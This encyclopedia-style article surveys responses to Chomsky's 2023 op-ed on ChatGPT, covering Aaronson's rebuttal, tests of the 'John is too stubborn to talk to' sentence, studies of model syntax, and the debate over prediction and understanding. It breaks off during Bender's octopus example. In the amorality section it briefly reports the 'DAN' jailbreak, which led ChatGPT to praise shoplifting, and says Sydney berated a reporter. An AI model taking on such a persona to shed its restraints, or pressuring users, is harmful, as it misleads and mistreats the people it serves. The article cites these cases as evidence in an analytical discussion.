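# Responses to Noam Chomsky's op-ed on ChatGPT

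## The op-ed's charges and Scott Aaronson's reply

On 8 March 2023 the New York Times published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an opinion essay by Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. Chomsky, then 94 and the most influential linguist of his time, held posts at MIT and the University of Arizona, and Roberts was a professor of linguistics at Cambridge (Oceanit, 2023). Watumull was director of artificial intelligence at Oceanit, a technology company. The three argued that chatbots like ChatGPT predict text without explaining anything, are incapable of moral thought and differ profoundly from people in how they use language. AI researchers and linguists responded within days, some of them angrily.

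The essay named three systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Sydney, the chat mode of the Bing search engine. Each ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, mainly to predict the next word. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training adjusts it to give a higher probability to the word that actually came next. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4, on 14 March, six days after the essay, so the first replies were about the GPT-3.5 version.

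### The charges

Chomsky and colleagues granted that the programs have uses, such as in computer programming or in finding rhymes for light verse. But they argued that the programs differ from the human mind in ways that leave them with "ineradicable defects".

They wrote that a program may well misread sentences like "John is too stubborn to talk to", taking it to mean that John refuses to talk to people when it means that nobody can reason with him. They suggested that the program might do so by false analogy with pairs like "John ate an apple" and "John ate", where the shorter sentence does mean that John ate something. They also wrote that such programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. Explaining them takes metalinguistic ability, the ability to analyse language (for example, to state a sentence's structure) as distinct from using it.

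Chomsky and his co-authors argue that machine learning's deepest flaw is that it can describe and predict but not explain. In their sense, an explanation includes a cause and covers what could and could not have happened, as well as what did or will happen.

They also wrote that the programs learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease. This claim draws on universal grammar, Chomsky's hypothesis that humans have an inborn capacity that limits which languages a child can acquire. An impossible language is an invented one whose rules, on this hypothesis, no child could acquire in the normal way.

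Chomsky and his co-authors also called the programs amoral. They argued that real intelligence limits its creativity with ethical principles, whereas ChatGPT takes no stand on anything. Fortune (2023) opened its report that day with a version of this complaint, that the technology might never manage the original and potentially controversial discussions that human brains are good at.

### Aaronson's answers

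Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin known mostly for his work on quantum computing, replied on his blog the next day. His short post, *The False Promise of Chomskyism* (2023), lists four reasons Chomsky condemns ChatGPT and gives each a sentence or two.

On stubborn John, his answer is that Chomsky never checked, and that ChatGPT got the sentence right when he tried it that morning.

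Aaronson then turns to the complaint that ChatGPT does not learn the way people do. Chomsky and his colleagues had contrasted a child, who builds a grammar from "minuscule data", with a program that needs hundreds of terabytes, and Aaronson doesn't dispute this. He adds that language models have "massively illuminated" at least one component of the human language faculty, which he calls its predictive coding component, "though clearly not all of it". Predictive coding is a theory from neuroscience that the brain constantly guesses its next input and learns from its errors, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. The remark is probably the most interesting in the post, but Aaronson makes it in a parenthesis and cites no experiment to support it. The success of language models does show that a learner can acquire much of a language through prediction, but finding out whether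 humans do so requires evidence about humans.

Stephen Downes (2023), who writes about education and learning technology, discussed the remark in a note with the same title as Aaronson's post. He read the remark as support for the view that people need no built-in rules or principles to learn a language. Aaronson's claim was much weaker, because if prediction is one component among several, a universal grammar could still be another.

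The third item on Aaronson's list is that ChatGPT could learn false facts or false grammatical systems from false training data. He replies, "how could it be otherwise?" This seems right for facts. A child whose parents and teachers all insisted that the earth is flat would believe it, at least for a while. But Chomsky has argued for decades that grammar is different. On his hypothesis, a child who heard only an impossible language would fail to acquire it normally, however much of it the child heard. The hypothesis may be false, but Aaronson doesn't address it here.

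His last item is amorality, which needs more room and comes at the end of this section.

The list omits explanation, which Chomsky and his colleagues had called the deepest matter of all. Aaronson comes closest to addressing it in an aside, where he says that the people who condemn ChatGPT for wrong answers and explanations would condemn it equally for right ones, and that Chomsky "promises as much in the essay". He presumably means the passage in which the three dismiss successful prediction without explanation as pseudoscience. He has a point, since a critic who counts every failure as proof and every success as irrelevant is hard to satisfy. But the passage is about right predictions. Chomsky and his colleagues don't say they would reject a right explanation, only that they doubt a language model will ever produce one.

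Aaronson closes by comparing Chomsky and his followers to the Jesuit astronomers who declined to look through Galileo's telescope. He suggests that they are angry at reality for producing something they did not predict. This is a guess about motive, and even if it is right, it does not affect whether the op-ed's charges are true.

### The web in 1993, and who took which side

A day later Aaronson added an update, partly withdrawing from the argument. He wrote that he probably did not need to spend emotional energy on people who consider language models "a laughable fad", just as he would not have needed to refute people who thought the same of the World Wide Web in 1993. Events, he said, would prove them wrong. He added that Bing, Microsoft's chatbot, was already doing a serviceable job of refuting Chomsky.

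Aaronson's comparison with the web works well against anyone who expected the public to lose interest in ChatGPT. He had noted in February that a hundred million people had signed up for it, in the fastest product launch in the history of the Internet. It is less clear that Chomsky and his co-authors held that view. They did limit the programs' usefulness to "some narrow domains", and their last line is that one can only laugh or cry at the programs' popularity. Those two remarks are vulnerable to the comparison. But the rest of the op-ed is about what language models are and what they can teach anyone about minds, and a product can become popular worldwide without settling either question. A reader made roughly this objection under Aaronson's next post on the subject, saying that Chomsky would probably agree that the models are useful, even transformative, but that his question is a scientific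 one about what humans do.

That next post, *On overexcitable children* (2023), was a satire in which the parents of some Ohio farm children sneer at the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a crash-prone toy that only "seems-to-fly" and sidesteps the true mystery of how birds do it. In the comments, Aaronson called Boeing's aircraft "lumbering", the op-ed's word for ChatGPT. The satire works against people who deny that the machine flies, but Chomsky is interested in the birds, which here stand for humans.

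On 11 March Aaronson reported, to his "astonishment and delight", that many AI experts who are hostile to language models were refusing to defend the essay. One such critic was the linguist Emily Bender, who had helped to popularise the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models. *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, by Gary Marcus, reports her complaints that the essay dwelt too much on grammaticality and that the debate about universal grammar was beside the point. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic about language models, defended the essay against her, Aaronson and several machine learning researchers. On 12 March Aaronson also quoted Christopher Manning, a professor of linguistics who works on language models, who described Chomsky as a profound innovator now trying to block exciting new approaches. The dispute continued into late April, when Mirfakhraie (2023) opened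 an email interview with Chomsky by raising the critics' response.

Marcus criticised Aaronson's tone, pointing out that his post called Chomsky's side "self-certain, hostile, and smug" while being all three itself. Aaronson replied that Chomsky had been nasty first, and in the New York Times, while he himself was writing on a personal blog. The source for this reply is a thread on r/SneerClub, a forum given to mocking Aaronson, whose participants copied it from his comment section.

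Commenters on the same forum put a lot of weight on who employed him. Aaronson was on a year's leave from his university to work on the theoretical foundations of AI safety at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He disclosed this in a note at the foot of the post. He wrote that he had taken the job partly because he already held these views, and that nobody at OpenAI had asked for the post or seen it beforehand. Readers may fairly discount his enthusiasm a little because of the job, but it does not affect his argument about grammar or his report about stubborn John, which anyone with a ChatGPT account could check.

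### The "intellectual godfather"

The opening sentence of Aaronson's reply was the most controversial. In it, he called Chomsky the "intellectual godfather" of a failed sixty-year attempt to build a machine that could hold a conversation, and complained that Chomsky was now condemning the attempt that had worked.

Readers immediately objected that Chomsky had never tried to build such a machine. Marcus made the same objection and called this Aaronson's biggest error. He wrote that Chomsky has spent his career trying to understand how humans acquire language. According to Marcus, if Chomsky had been asked about AI, he would have said roughly that human language acquisition is still a mystery, so engineers who ignore it are missing an essential source of insight and have started too early.

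By the time Marcus published, Aaronson had already inserted a reply to the readers. He asked them to stop calling him an ignoramus and said he knew "perfectly well" that Chomsky had never worked on AI. He said he had meant only that the people in AI who dismiss language models treat Chomsky as an authority, and that Chomsky endorses their views in the essay. He referred readers to Peter Norvig, an AI researcher who had debated Chomsky earlier, for the history. The sentence on the blog now has the words "godfather" and "god" side by side, which looks like an edit to fit this explanation. Marcus wrote that he would be embarrassed to publish such a correction.

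Marcus is right about Chomsky's career, but he overstates what Aaronson wrote. "Intellectual godfather" can describe someone whose ideas other people tried to build with. Even a participant defending Chomsky on r/SneerClub wrote that many people had used Chomskyan models to build language-processing tools, with some success in analysing language and little in producing it. The same participant wrote that Chomsky himself had always denied that his work offered a basis for AI. An article in The Conversation for Chomsky's ninety-fifth birthday goes further and credits him with setting the basic challenge for the whole field, including neural networks, which would make him godfather to the effort that succeeded as well.

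One could defend a related claim, that engineers took up rule-based grammar, partly under Chomsky's influence, and it did not give them a machine that could hold a conversation. Aaronson's addendum defends a different claim, about whom today's sceptics look up to. Neither claim counts against Chomsky's essay. The failure of other people's machines is poor evidence about how children learn to speak.

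### Mars and the charge of amorality

The only real ChatGPT output in the essay is from a conversation Watumull had with it about Mars. He asked whether it would be moral to terraform the planet, that is, to make it able to support human life. The answer was that the question is complex and controversial and depends on one's perspective, with the value of a new home for life on one side and the wrong of altering a planet's natural state on the other. When Watumull asked for ChatGPT's own perspective, the reply was that an AI has none, followed by more considerations on both sides. He asked why it had none, and the reply was that a machine learning model has no experiences, feelings or consciousness. When he asked whether a human may morally seek moral advice from an amoral AI, he got another survey of arguments. Finally, he asked whether ChatGPT's moral indifference was immoral. The answer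 was that a system without moral beliefs can be neither moral nor immoral, and that responsibility lies with the humans who design, train and use it.

Chomsky and colleagues saw "something like the banality of evil" in ChatGPT's answers, and described the last one as a "just following orders" defence. The first phrase comes from Hannah Arendt's account of the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who pleaded that he had obeyed orders.

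Aaronson replied that OpenAI chose ChatGPT's neutrality and imposed it through reinforcement learning. In this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training rewards the model for giving the kind they rate highly. Among other things, this training shapes what a chatbot declines to say. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI made this choice because ChatGPT is a consumer product, and that the people who condemn it for avoiding controversial stands would condemn it much more loudly if it took them.

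Chomsky and his colleagues agree with Aaronson that ChatGPT's neutrality came from its developers. They wrote that its programmers "crudely restricted" it from adding anything new to controversial discussions. But they disagree with him about why. They argue that the programmers had to restrict it because it cannot reason from moral principles, and they cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that flooded the internet with racist and misogynistic messages in 2016 after trolls fed it offensive material. Aaronson thinks the reason was commercial, and both explanations could easily be true.

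One way to separate them is to see what the same kind of system does when it is less restricted. Aaronson had described such cases two weeks earlier. Users had found that they could tell ChatGPT to play "DAN" (for "Do Anything Now"), an unconstrained alter ego. As DAN, it would explain why shoplifting is awesome, though it sometimes broke off to add that this was only in fun and that nobody should do it. Sydney, which Microsoft had restrained less at first, professed love to one reporter and berated another for planning to publish their conversation without its consent.

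So these systems could take a position when their training or the prompt allowed it, which makes the Mars conversation much weaker evidence that they couldn't. The blandness was a product decision. ChatGPT's statements that it had no moral beliefs, which Chomsky and his co-authors treat as a kind of plea, were very likely a product decision too.

But the shoplifting case doesn't help Aaronson much either. If a program recommends theft under one prompt and warns against it a moment later, that is evidence that it can generate moral verdicts, but not that any principle keeps them consistent. The lack of such a principle was the op-ed's central charge. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that such programs either "overgenerate", endorsing ethical and unethical decisions alike, or "undergenerate", committing to nothing. Aaronson explains the undergenerating. He concedes more than he answers about the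 overgenerating, because if OpenAI had to add the restraint afterwards, next-word prediction had not supplied it. He does not concede that restraint from later training must be fake, and the op-ed offers only the Mars transcript to support that claim.

The Eichmann comparison works only if ChatGPT can reason morally, which Chomsky and his co-authors deny. Arendt criticized Eichmann for not thinking about what he was doing when he could have. If ChatGPT cannot reason morally at all, then its statement that responsibility lies with its makers and users is correct, and neither banal nor evil.

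Terraforming Mars was also a weak test. Many thoughtful people have no settled view on it, and it would be unsurprising for an ethics lecturer to answer with a survey of the arguments. A stronger test would use a question where a neutral survey is clearly the wrong response. Bill Gates described something close to this in a passage that Aaronson quoted later that month. Gates and others at a meeting with OpenAI asked its GPT model what to say to a father with a sick child, and he thought the answer was probably better than most people in the room would have given. This is a single anecdote from the co-founder of a company in partnership with OpenAI, and the answer shows tact more than moral judgement. Still, it would be odd to describe that answer as "apathy", the word the essay used for the Mars answers.

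## The sentence about stubborn John, tested on ChatGPT and later models

The op-ed gives only one example of a sentence that ChatGPT might misread, and anyone can test it by typing it in. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that such a program may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John is too stubborn to talk to anyone, when it means that he is too stubborn for others to talk to. The difference depends on the final "to", which is easy to miss.

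### How the sentence works

In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John would do the talking, but his stubbornness prevents it. Removing "Bill" changes both the talker and the listener, so in "John is too stubborn to talk to", other people would talk to John.

By contrast, John is the eater in both sentences of the op-ed's comparison pair, "John ate an apple" and "John ate". A learner who had picked up this pattern and noticed that "talk to Bill" resembles "ate an apple" would wrongly expect John to remain the talker when "Bill" is dropped, and would take the missing listener to be someone or other.

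The sentence belongs to a family in which the reader finds a verb's missing object earlier in the sentence. The best-known pair is "John is easy to please" and "John is eager to please". Fong put this pair to ChatGPT and Google's Bard in *Generative AI and Language Understanding*, a set of slides from the University of Arizona. He advises students to look for the arguments of "please", meaning the person who pleases and the person who is pleased. In the first sentence other people please John, and in the second he pleases them.

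Chomsky has used the sentence about stubborn John since at least 1986, when it appeared in his book *Knowledge of Language* along with the sentences about John and the apple. There he was writing about how children learn language. He argued that English-speaking children come to read the sentence correctly even though nobody teaches them to and the obvious analogy would mislead them. He took this as evidence for universal grammar. Downes notes that Chomsky calls the puzzle of how children know what they weren't taught Plato's problem.

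In 1986 the argument was over how children manage to interpret the sentence correctly, since everyone could agree that they do. The op-ed turned it into a prediction about whether ChatGPT would interpret the sentence correctly, which people in 2023 could check only by asking it.

### The trials of March 2023

The best-documented trial is in the MetaFilter thread *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), where a user called justkevin posted his result early on the morning the op-ed was published. He asked ChatGPT what the phrase "John is too stubborn to talk to" means. It answered that John is unwilling to listen to others or change his opinions, even when faced with new evidence, and that the speaker implies it is "difficult or impossible to communicate with John".

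That reading is right, or close enough. The answer implies that John is the one being talked to, and nothing in it suggests that he refuses to speak. But it isn't explicit about who would be talking to whom, and justkevin did not try the longer sentence with "Bill" for comparison. Asking who would do the talking in each sentence would have been a cleaner test.

Aaronson reported success but gave neither his prompt nor ChatGPT's answer. He also oddly described the problem as one of sentences that could also be sentence fragments. Downes repeated that phrase as if Chomsky had written it, and added that ChatGPT "handles the task just fine". The op-ed's question was who talks to whom, and it never mentions fragments. A program could recognise a complete sentence and still misidentify who is talking to whom.

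Both trials used GPT-3.5. Documented tests of the sentence on GPT-4 are hard to find, probably because GPT-3.5 had already succeeded, which left little reason to try.

### What a right answer shows

Chomsky and colleagues wrote that the programs "may well predict" the wrong reading and "might" draw the analogy with the apple, so one right answer does not refute their forecast. But they used the example to support an unhedged claim, that the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". A mistake that a program might make is poor support for that claim. One of the three was already questioning ChatGPT about Mars for the same essay and could have asked it about the John sentence too.

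A better defense of the op-ed is that ChatGPT's training text may have included the answer. The sentence had been in print for 37 years, usually with Chomsky's analysis next to it, and linguists have discussed it many times. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT learned the correct paraphrase from these sources, because the company has not published the training text.

The word "stubborn" also makes the sentence an easier test. Stubborn people are hard to talk to, so a program that ignored grammar and relied on associations between ideas would probably still arrive at the right reading. "John is too shy to talk to" would be harder. Shy people tend not to talk, which suggests the wrong reading, but the grammar still makes John the listener. A series of such sentences, with new names and adjectives, would also address much of the worry about training text.

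Marcus raised a more general objection to both sides. ChatGPT is "wildly stochastic and unreliable", he wrote, "so single examples prove little". It is stochastic because it usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same question can get different answers. This counts against justkevin's and Aaronson's trials, but it counts at least as much against the op-ed, which reported no trial of the sentence. Answering the question required testing many sentences repeatedly and asking people the same questions.

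### Seven models and 400 people

Marcus later helped run such a study. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Google's Bard and Gemini, Meta's Llama 2, Falcon and Mixtral. The models read short texts made of common words and constructions, each followed by a question. One text said that John deceived Mary and that Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. The correct answer was yes. The researchers put each question to each model three times in two settings, one asking for a single word and the other allowing an answer of any length. They also put the questions to 400 people, and collected 26,680 answers in total from the models and people.

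As a group, the models did no better than chance, while the people were mostly right. This is the result in the abstract, but the average hides a wide spread:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 83 per cent |
| Llama 2 | 66 per cent |
| Falcon | 66 per cent |
| Mixtral | no better than chance |
| Bard | below chance |

ChatGPT-4 was significantly more accurate than each of the other six systems. The average over all seven would have been different if the researchers had picked more models like Bard or more like ChatGPT-4. So the study supports the claim that most chatbots of the time were bad at such questions and the best was decent but unreliable, but not the broader claim that language models in general answer them at random.

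Dentella and colleagues anticipated the complaint about averages. They replied that 51 of the people got everything right and ChatGPT-4 did not, so the best model was still worse than the best humans. That is true, but it compares ChatGPT-4 with the top eighth of the people, and the other 349 also made errors. Some of those errors may have been reasonable readings. One text said that Steve hugged Molly and that Donna was kissed by Molly, and then asked whether Molly was kissed. The expected answer is no, but a person who thinks of kissing as mutual might say yes.

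Across three runs of each question, Bard gave the same answer every time on only 66 per cent of the questions, and Falcon, the most consistent model, on 83 per cent. People almost never changed their answers. The models were also less accurate when they could answer at length, as ChatGPT did for justkevin, while length made no difference to people's accuracy. As Marcus had said, a single right answer about the stubborn sentence from a 2023 chatbot was therefore weak evidence that it would be right again.

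Dentella and colleagues suggest that the models lack an operation for combining the meanings of words according to grammar. The results for Bard and Mixtral fit that suggestion fairly well, but a score of 83 per cent fits it less well, because the questions depend on who did what to whom and guessing would be right about half the time. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the 2023 scores are a poor guide to current systems.

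### Explaining the syntax

Chomsky and colleagues also wrote that the programs may misread the sentence "because" they cannot explain the rules of English syntax. This is a strange inference for Chomsky to make, since the op-ed itself describes a child who builds a grammar unconsciously and linguists who then work out an explicit version "consciously and laboriously". Almost every English speaker reads the sentence correctly, though almost none could explain the rule behind it, so a program's failure to explain the rule is no reason to expect it to misread the sentence.

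The claim about explaining can be tested separately. In *Large Linguistic Models*, Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to draw tree diagrams of sentences, as linguistics students do. A tree diagram groups words into phrases, and those phrases into larger ones. The project grew out of a tweet that Beguš posted on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.

One of their sentences was "I saw an elephant with binoculars", and the prompt asked for every possible structure. GPT-4 produced two trees. One attached "with binoculars" to "saw", meaning that the speaker looked through the binoculars, and the other attached it to "elephant", meaning that the elephant had them. The explanation matched each tree to its meaning. GPT-4 made mistakes of detail, such as skipping levels in the trees and placing a verb where linguists would put it for French.

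GPT-3.5 did much worse. It produced one tree, with the past tense in the wrong place, and attempted the other only after a further prompt. Its explanation mentioned that some linguists might draw the sentence differently, but not that the two structures mean different things. So the op-ed's charge was roughly right about the model available when it was written, but no longer right once GPT-4 came out.

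The worry about training text applies here too, as Beguš and colleagues point out, because the elephant sentence appears in many introductory textbooks. They therefore tried "I fed my baby turtles", adapted from a joke in a web comic, and GPT-4 again found both readings: the speaker fed some baby turtles, or fed turtles to a baby. It also handled variations with other animals, such as mice. The training text almost certainly contained plenty of linguistics, so GPT-4 had presumably learned the method from linguists, but it could apply the method to sentences that were not in the textbooks.

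Linguists who tried GPT-4 that spring had mixed impressions. Kahn (2023), in *GPT-4 producing f-structures*, posted some of its analyses to a mailing list for a rival theory of grammar and passed on a colleague's view that they were at undergraduate level. Miriam Butt, a linguist at Konstanz, found the analyses fluent but noticed labels that the theory does not use. Vijay Saraswat, who led an AI group at a Wall Street bank, had GPT-4 translate sentences into logical formulas and called its ability to correct itself startling. In one of his examples, though, he had typed out a different formula and asked whether the answer shouldn't be that instead, and GPT-4 agreed.

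Another member of the list reported that ChatGPT failed on "I stole a book and Peter kisses from Mary", in which the reader has to supply a second "stole" after "Peter". ChatGPT lectured him about theft and told him to return "Peter's kisses from Mary". He did not say which version he used. Many people would also have to reread the sentence, since it has no comma.

A larger, later version of the study by Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes included o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The researchers used 120 complex sentences, some of them ambiguous and others testing recursion, the placing of a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, as in "the astronomy the ancients we revere studied". They also invented 30 miniature languages and asked the models to work out the rules governing their sounds. The o1 model did far better than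 the others, including GPT-4, at drawing trees and finding the sound rules. The invented languages are the best answer to the worry about training text, because no linguist had written about them. A model could have learned the general method from textbooks, but it had to find each language's rules in the data.

*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, published in December 2025 by Murphy, Leivada and colleagues, again including Marcus, provides the most direct evidence on the other side. They tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a smaller reasoning model of the same kind as o1. It passed simple tests such as counting the letters in "strawberry", but it failed to generalise basic rules for building phrases and had trouble with comparatives. Dentella and colleagues had earlier given GPT-3 and ChatGPT-3.5 the comparative "More people have been to Russia than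 I have", and both wrongly accepted it. The sentence sounds fine until one tries to say what it means, and people often accept it at first too. The failures of o3-mini-high show that its grasp of syntax had gaps, but one good explanation of a new sentence is enough to refute the op-ed's claim that such programs cannot explain syntax at all.

In 2023 Beguš and colleagues left open whether a model could offer linguists any new insight, and none had by the time the o1 results came out. No discovery about grammar by a model seems to have become widely known since, though the o1 results don't show what the models of 2026 can do. Requiring a discovery would in any case set a much higher standard than the op-ed did, since students explain the rules of English syntax in exams without having discovered them.

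## Whether good prediction amounts to understanding

The op-ed claimed that language models could not explain anything, however well they predicted. English syntax was only a small part of what it said they could not explain.

### The falling apple

The op-ed uses a dropped apple to distinguish description, prediction and explanation. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds a cause, such as gravity, and a counterfactual, which is a claim about cases that have not happened, such as "Any such object would fall." The speaker can then say that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. "That is thinking", Chomsky and his two co-authors wrote. Some machine learning enthusiasts were proud of programs that predict the motion of physical bodies without using Newton's laws, but the three wrote that such prediction,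 "even when successful, is pseudoscience".

"Pseudoscience" is the wrong word for prediction without explanation. Karl Popper, the philosopher the op-ed quotes in its next sentence, used the word for theories that no observation could count against, but a program's forecast of where Mars will be next month can turn out to be wrong. Kepler's laws, in the seventeenth century, similarly gave the shape and timing of the planets' orbits but no force, which Newton supplied decades later. It would have been fair to call both Kepler's laws and the programs incomplete.

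The op-ed also mixes two senses of probability when it contrasts Popper's statement that scientists seek "powerful and highly improbable theories" with programs that "trade merely in probabilities". Popper meant theories that make many claims about the world and so run a high risk of being false, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to words. "Space-time" is a very likely continuation of "Einstein showed that mass bends", even though the theory itself was highly improbable in Popper's sense.

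Chomsky had made a purer version of the argument in a 2012 interview, which *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) quotes at length. He imagined someone abolishing the physics department and feeding a giant computer endless videotapes of what happens outside the window. He granted that the computer would predict the view better than physicists ever will, but argued that it still would not provide the kind of understanding that the sciences aim at, so no improvement in prediction alone would have changed his mind.

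The op-ed does not report that anyone asked ChatGPT about the apple. Piantadosi writes that models of the time handled the op-ed's counterfactuals correctly, but he includes no transcript. The question about the apple would have been a weak test anyway, because explanations of why apples fall are common in writing, and a program could repeat one without being able to explain anything new.

On the day the op-ed came out, the blogger Kevin Drum asked a better question in *The descendants of ChatGPT will eventually be smarter than us*, on his site Jabberwocking: why should causal explanation be impossible for every program of this kind? He accepted that ChatGPT itself had not rediscovered Newton's physics. He argued mostly that people are overrated, since they too rely on crude pattern matching and often don't know why they do things. That may be true, but it doesn't show how a program trained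 to predict could identify causes.

### Sutskever's argument

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the clearest statement of the view opposite to the op-ed's, though he was not responding to it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 March 2023 that a network can predict the next token (a word or part of one) well only if it understands the "underlying reality" that produced the text. He agreed that the models do statistics, but said that to capture the statistics of text compactly, a network has to work out what in the world, and in people's thoughts and feelings, produces them.

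Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Predicting text well requires a model of what the text is about.
2. Large language models predict text well.
3. Having such a model is understanding.
4. **So** large language models understand.

Sutskever had illustrated the idea earlier that month with a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and a reader has to have followed the clues to predict that name reliably. The example is persuasive about the name, but very few words in a detective novel depend on who the murderer is, and a network could become excellent at predicting the rest without working that out. The claim that prediction requires a model of the world is therefore most plausible for a near-perfect predictor, and the systems of 2023 were some way short of that. Much of the argument's force comes from shifting the meaning of predicting "well"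 from "almost perfectly" to "impressively".

Sutskever knew about the shortfall. Patel asked him what the reason would be if language models had little economic effect by 2030. Sutskever thought that outcome unlikely, but said the reason would probably be a lack of reliability. He compared the models to a self-driving Tesla, which seems able to do everything but still needs a lot of improvement.

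Some evidence suggests that prediction teaches a network more than which words go together. Piantadosi describes studies that found patterns in the internal states of language models closely resembling the tree diagrams linguists draw, although the models were trained only to predict text. He thinks the models infer hidden structure because it helps them predict. This supports a modest version of Sutskever's claim, limited to the structure of sentences, but it doesn't show that the models also infer gravity.

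Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, also cite as a warning a well-known case of high scores without any such structure. Each test question gave a short argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model then had to choose which of two statements fitted the argument: that grand theft auto is a felony, or that it is not. BERT, an earlier Google language model, scored nearly as well as people. Then researchers found that words like "not" helped give away the answer. When they rewrote the test to remove the clue, BERT did about as well as guessing.

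BERT's failure shows that a good score on one test can come from a shortcut. It is weaker evidence about Sutskever's case, because a shortcut that works on one test does not help much in predicting every kind of text. Mitchell and Krakauer reply that models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers may have shortcuts for almost everything, too subtle for people to notice. But they also ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations shortcuts if they never failed.

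Whether good prediction amounts to understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and the field had no agreed answer. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 researchers who work on language processing. Fifty-one per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

A month later, in a talk at Stanford, Sutskever made a much weaker claim than the one he had made to Patel. According to the transcript, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), he said that it is hard to give a clean answer to what understanding means for a neural network, while its prediction error is easy to measure. "So we say we want understanding, but we can optimize prediction", he said. This makes prediction a measurable stand-in for understanding, and prediction can improve even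 when understanding does not. He also said that a person can learn calculus from two textbooks and perhaps 200 exercises, while a network needs a very large number of books. Mitchell and Krakauer count needing little data among the marks of human understanding, along with simple models and clear causes.

### Cats' legs and broken clocks

In the days after the op-ed, several prominent researchers argued about it on a machine learning mailing list. Marcus took part and quoted the exchange in his defence of Chomsky.

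Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist and a leader of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, attacked the op-ed's apple example and offered his own examples. Marcus conceded that the apple example was anecdotal, but wrote that Sejnowski's were no better. Sejnowski also argued that a nonsense question gets a nonsense answer, because language models "mirror the intelligence of the prompt". Marcus answered with a clear request, involving counting and sorting, for which ChatGPT got the details wrong. This case shows that bad prompts don't explain every bad answer. Sejnowski's remark is also awkward for a defender of ChatGPT, because if good answers depend on good prompts, some of the intelligence in them may belong to the person asking.

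Tom Dietterich, a professor of machine learning, then described ChatGPT's "understanding" (his quotation marks) as "patches of competence separated by regions of incompetence and incoherence". He wrote that it would be much stronger if it could fill the gaps using general causal models, and asked how a system could learn such models and how anyone could test whether it had. Marcus presents this as an attempt to credit ChatGPT with deep comprehension, which seems unfair, since Dietterich had conceded most of what the op-ed said about causes. But he treated the lack of causal models as a research problem, while the op-ed treated it as a permanent defect.

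Marcus replied by asking whether a broken clock that is right twice a day has patches of understanding of time. He also asked whether anyone would say that an n-gram model understood grammar if 80 per cent of its output were grammatical. An n-gram model is an older kind of program that chooses each word from counts of which words have followed the previous few.

A broken clock can give the right answer without understanding anything, but it shows the same time whatever the hour. ChatGPT's answers change with the question and are right far more often than luck would allow. The n-gram model is a better comparison because its successes are not accidents, and it shows that counting can produce decent English. It is less clear how much that tells us about ChatGPT, because an n-gram model typically predicts each word from only the handful before it. Piantadosi had ChatGPT write a story about ants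 in which it correctly brought back a character's name from dozens of words earlier.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, joined the discussion with an example from his former student James Martens, who had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has. ChatGPT answered 4. Hinton had then asked a young man with a learning disability the same question. The young man pointed two fingers of each hand down to represent the legs on each side of the cat, and also answered 4. Hinton wrote that the young man gets by quite well in the world, and that nobody would conclude from this one mistake that he understands nothing.

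Hinton's example proves that an occasional misunderstanding is compatible with understanding, but not that ChatGPT understands anything. People know that the young man understands many things because they have seen him live his life. Even his mistake came with evidence of how he made it, while ChatGPT's answer of 4 came with none. His fingers show that he had a cat in mind and had misheard or misread which part of it the question was about.

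Marcus accepted that people can understand some things and not others, but replied that behaviour alone does not reveal what is going on inside, so psychologists look at errors and at how well a skill carries over to new cases. He cited Minerva, a language model for mathematics, which apparently managed two-digit arithmetic but failed completely at multiplying four-digit numbers. He concluded that it was matching stored examples and had not grasped multiplication. This is much better evidence than the clock, though most people also need paper to multiply four-digit numbers. Sutskever similarly told Patel that language models were bad at reasoning in several steps mainly when they could not "think out loud".

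In a later essay, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Marcus conceded that one might credit language models with "some shallow level of understanding" but doubted that they have deep understanding. This view is fairly close to Dietterich's idea of patches.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender rejected the op-ed, though she thought no more highly of ChatGPT than Chomsky did. Marcus complained that she called universal grammar beside the point without giving an argument, and mocked her for ending her posts (reproduced on the blog New Savanna) by referring readers to a magazine profile of herself. But the profile, *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), contains the argument.

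In a thought experiment that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and it learns to predict one islander's replies so well that it can impersonate him. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and that she has some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give her useful advice.

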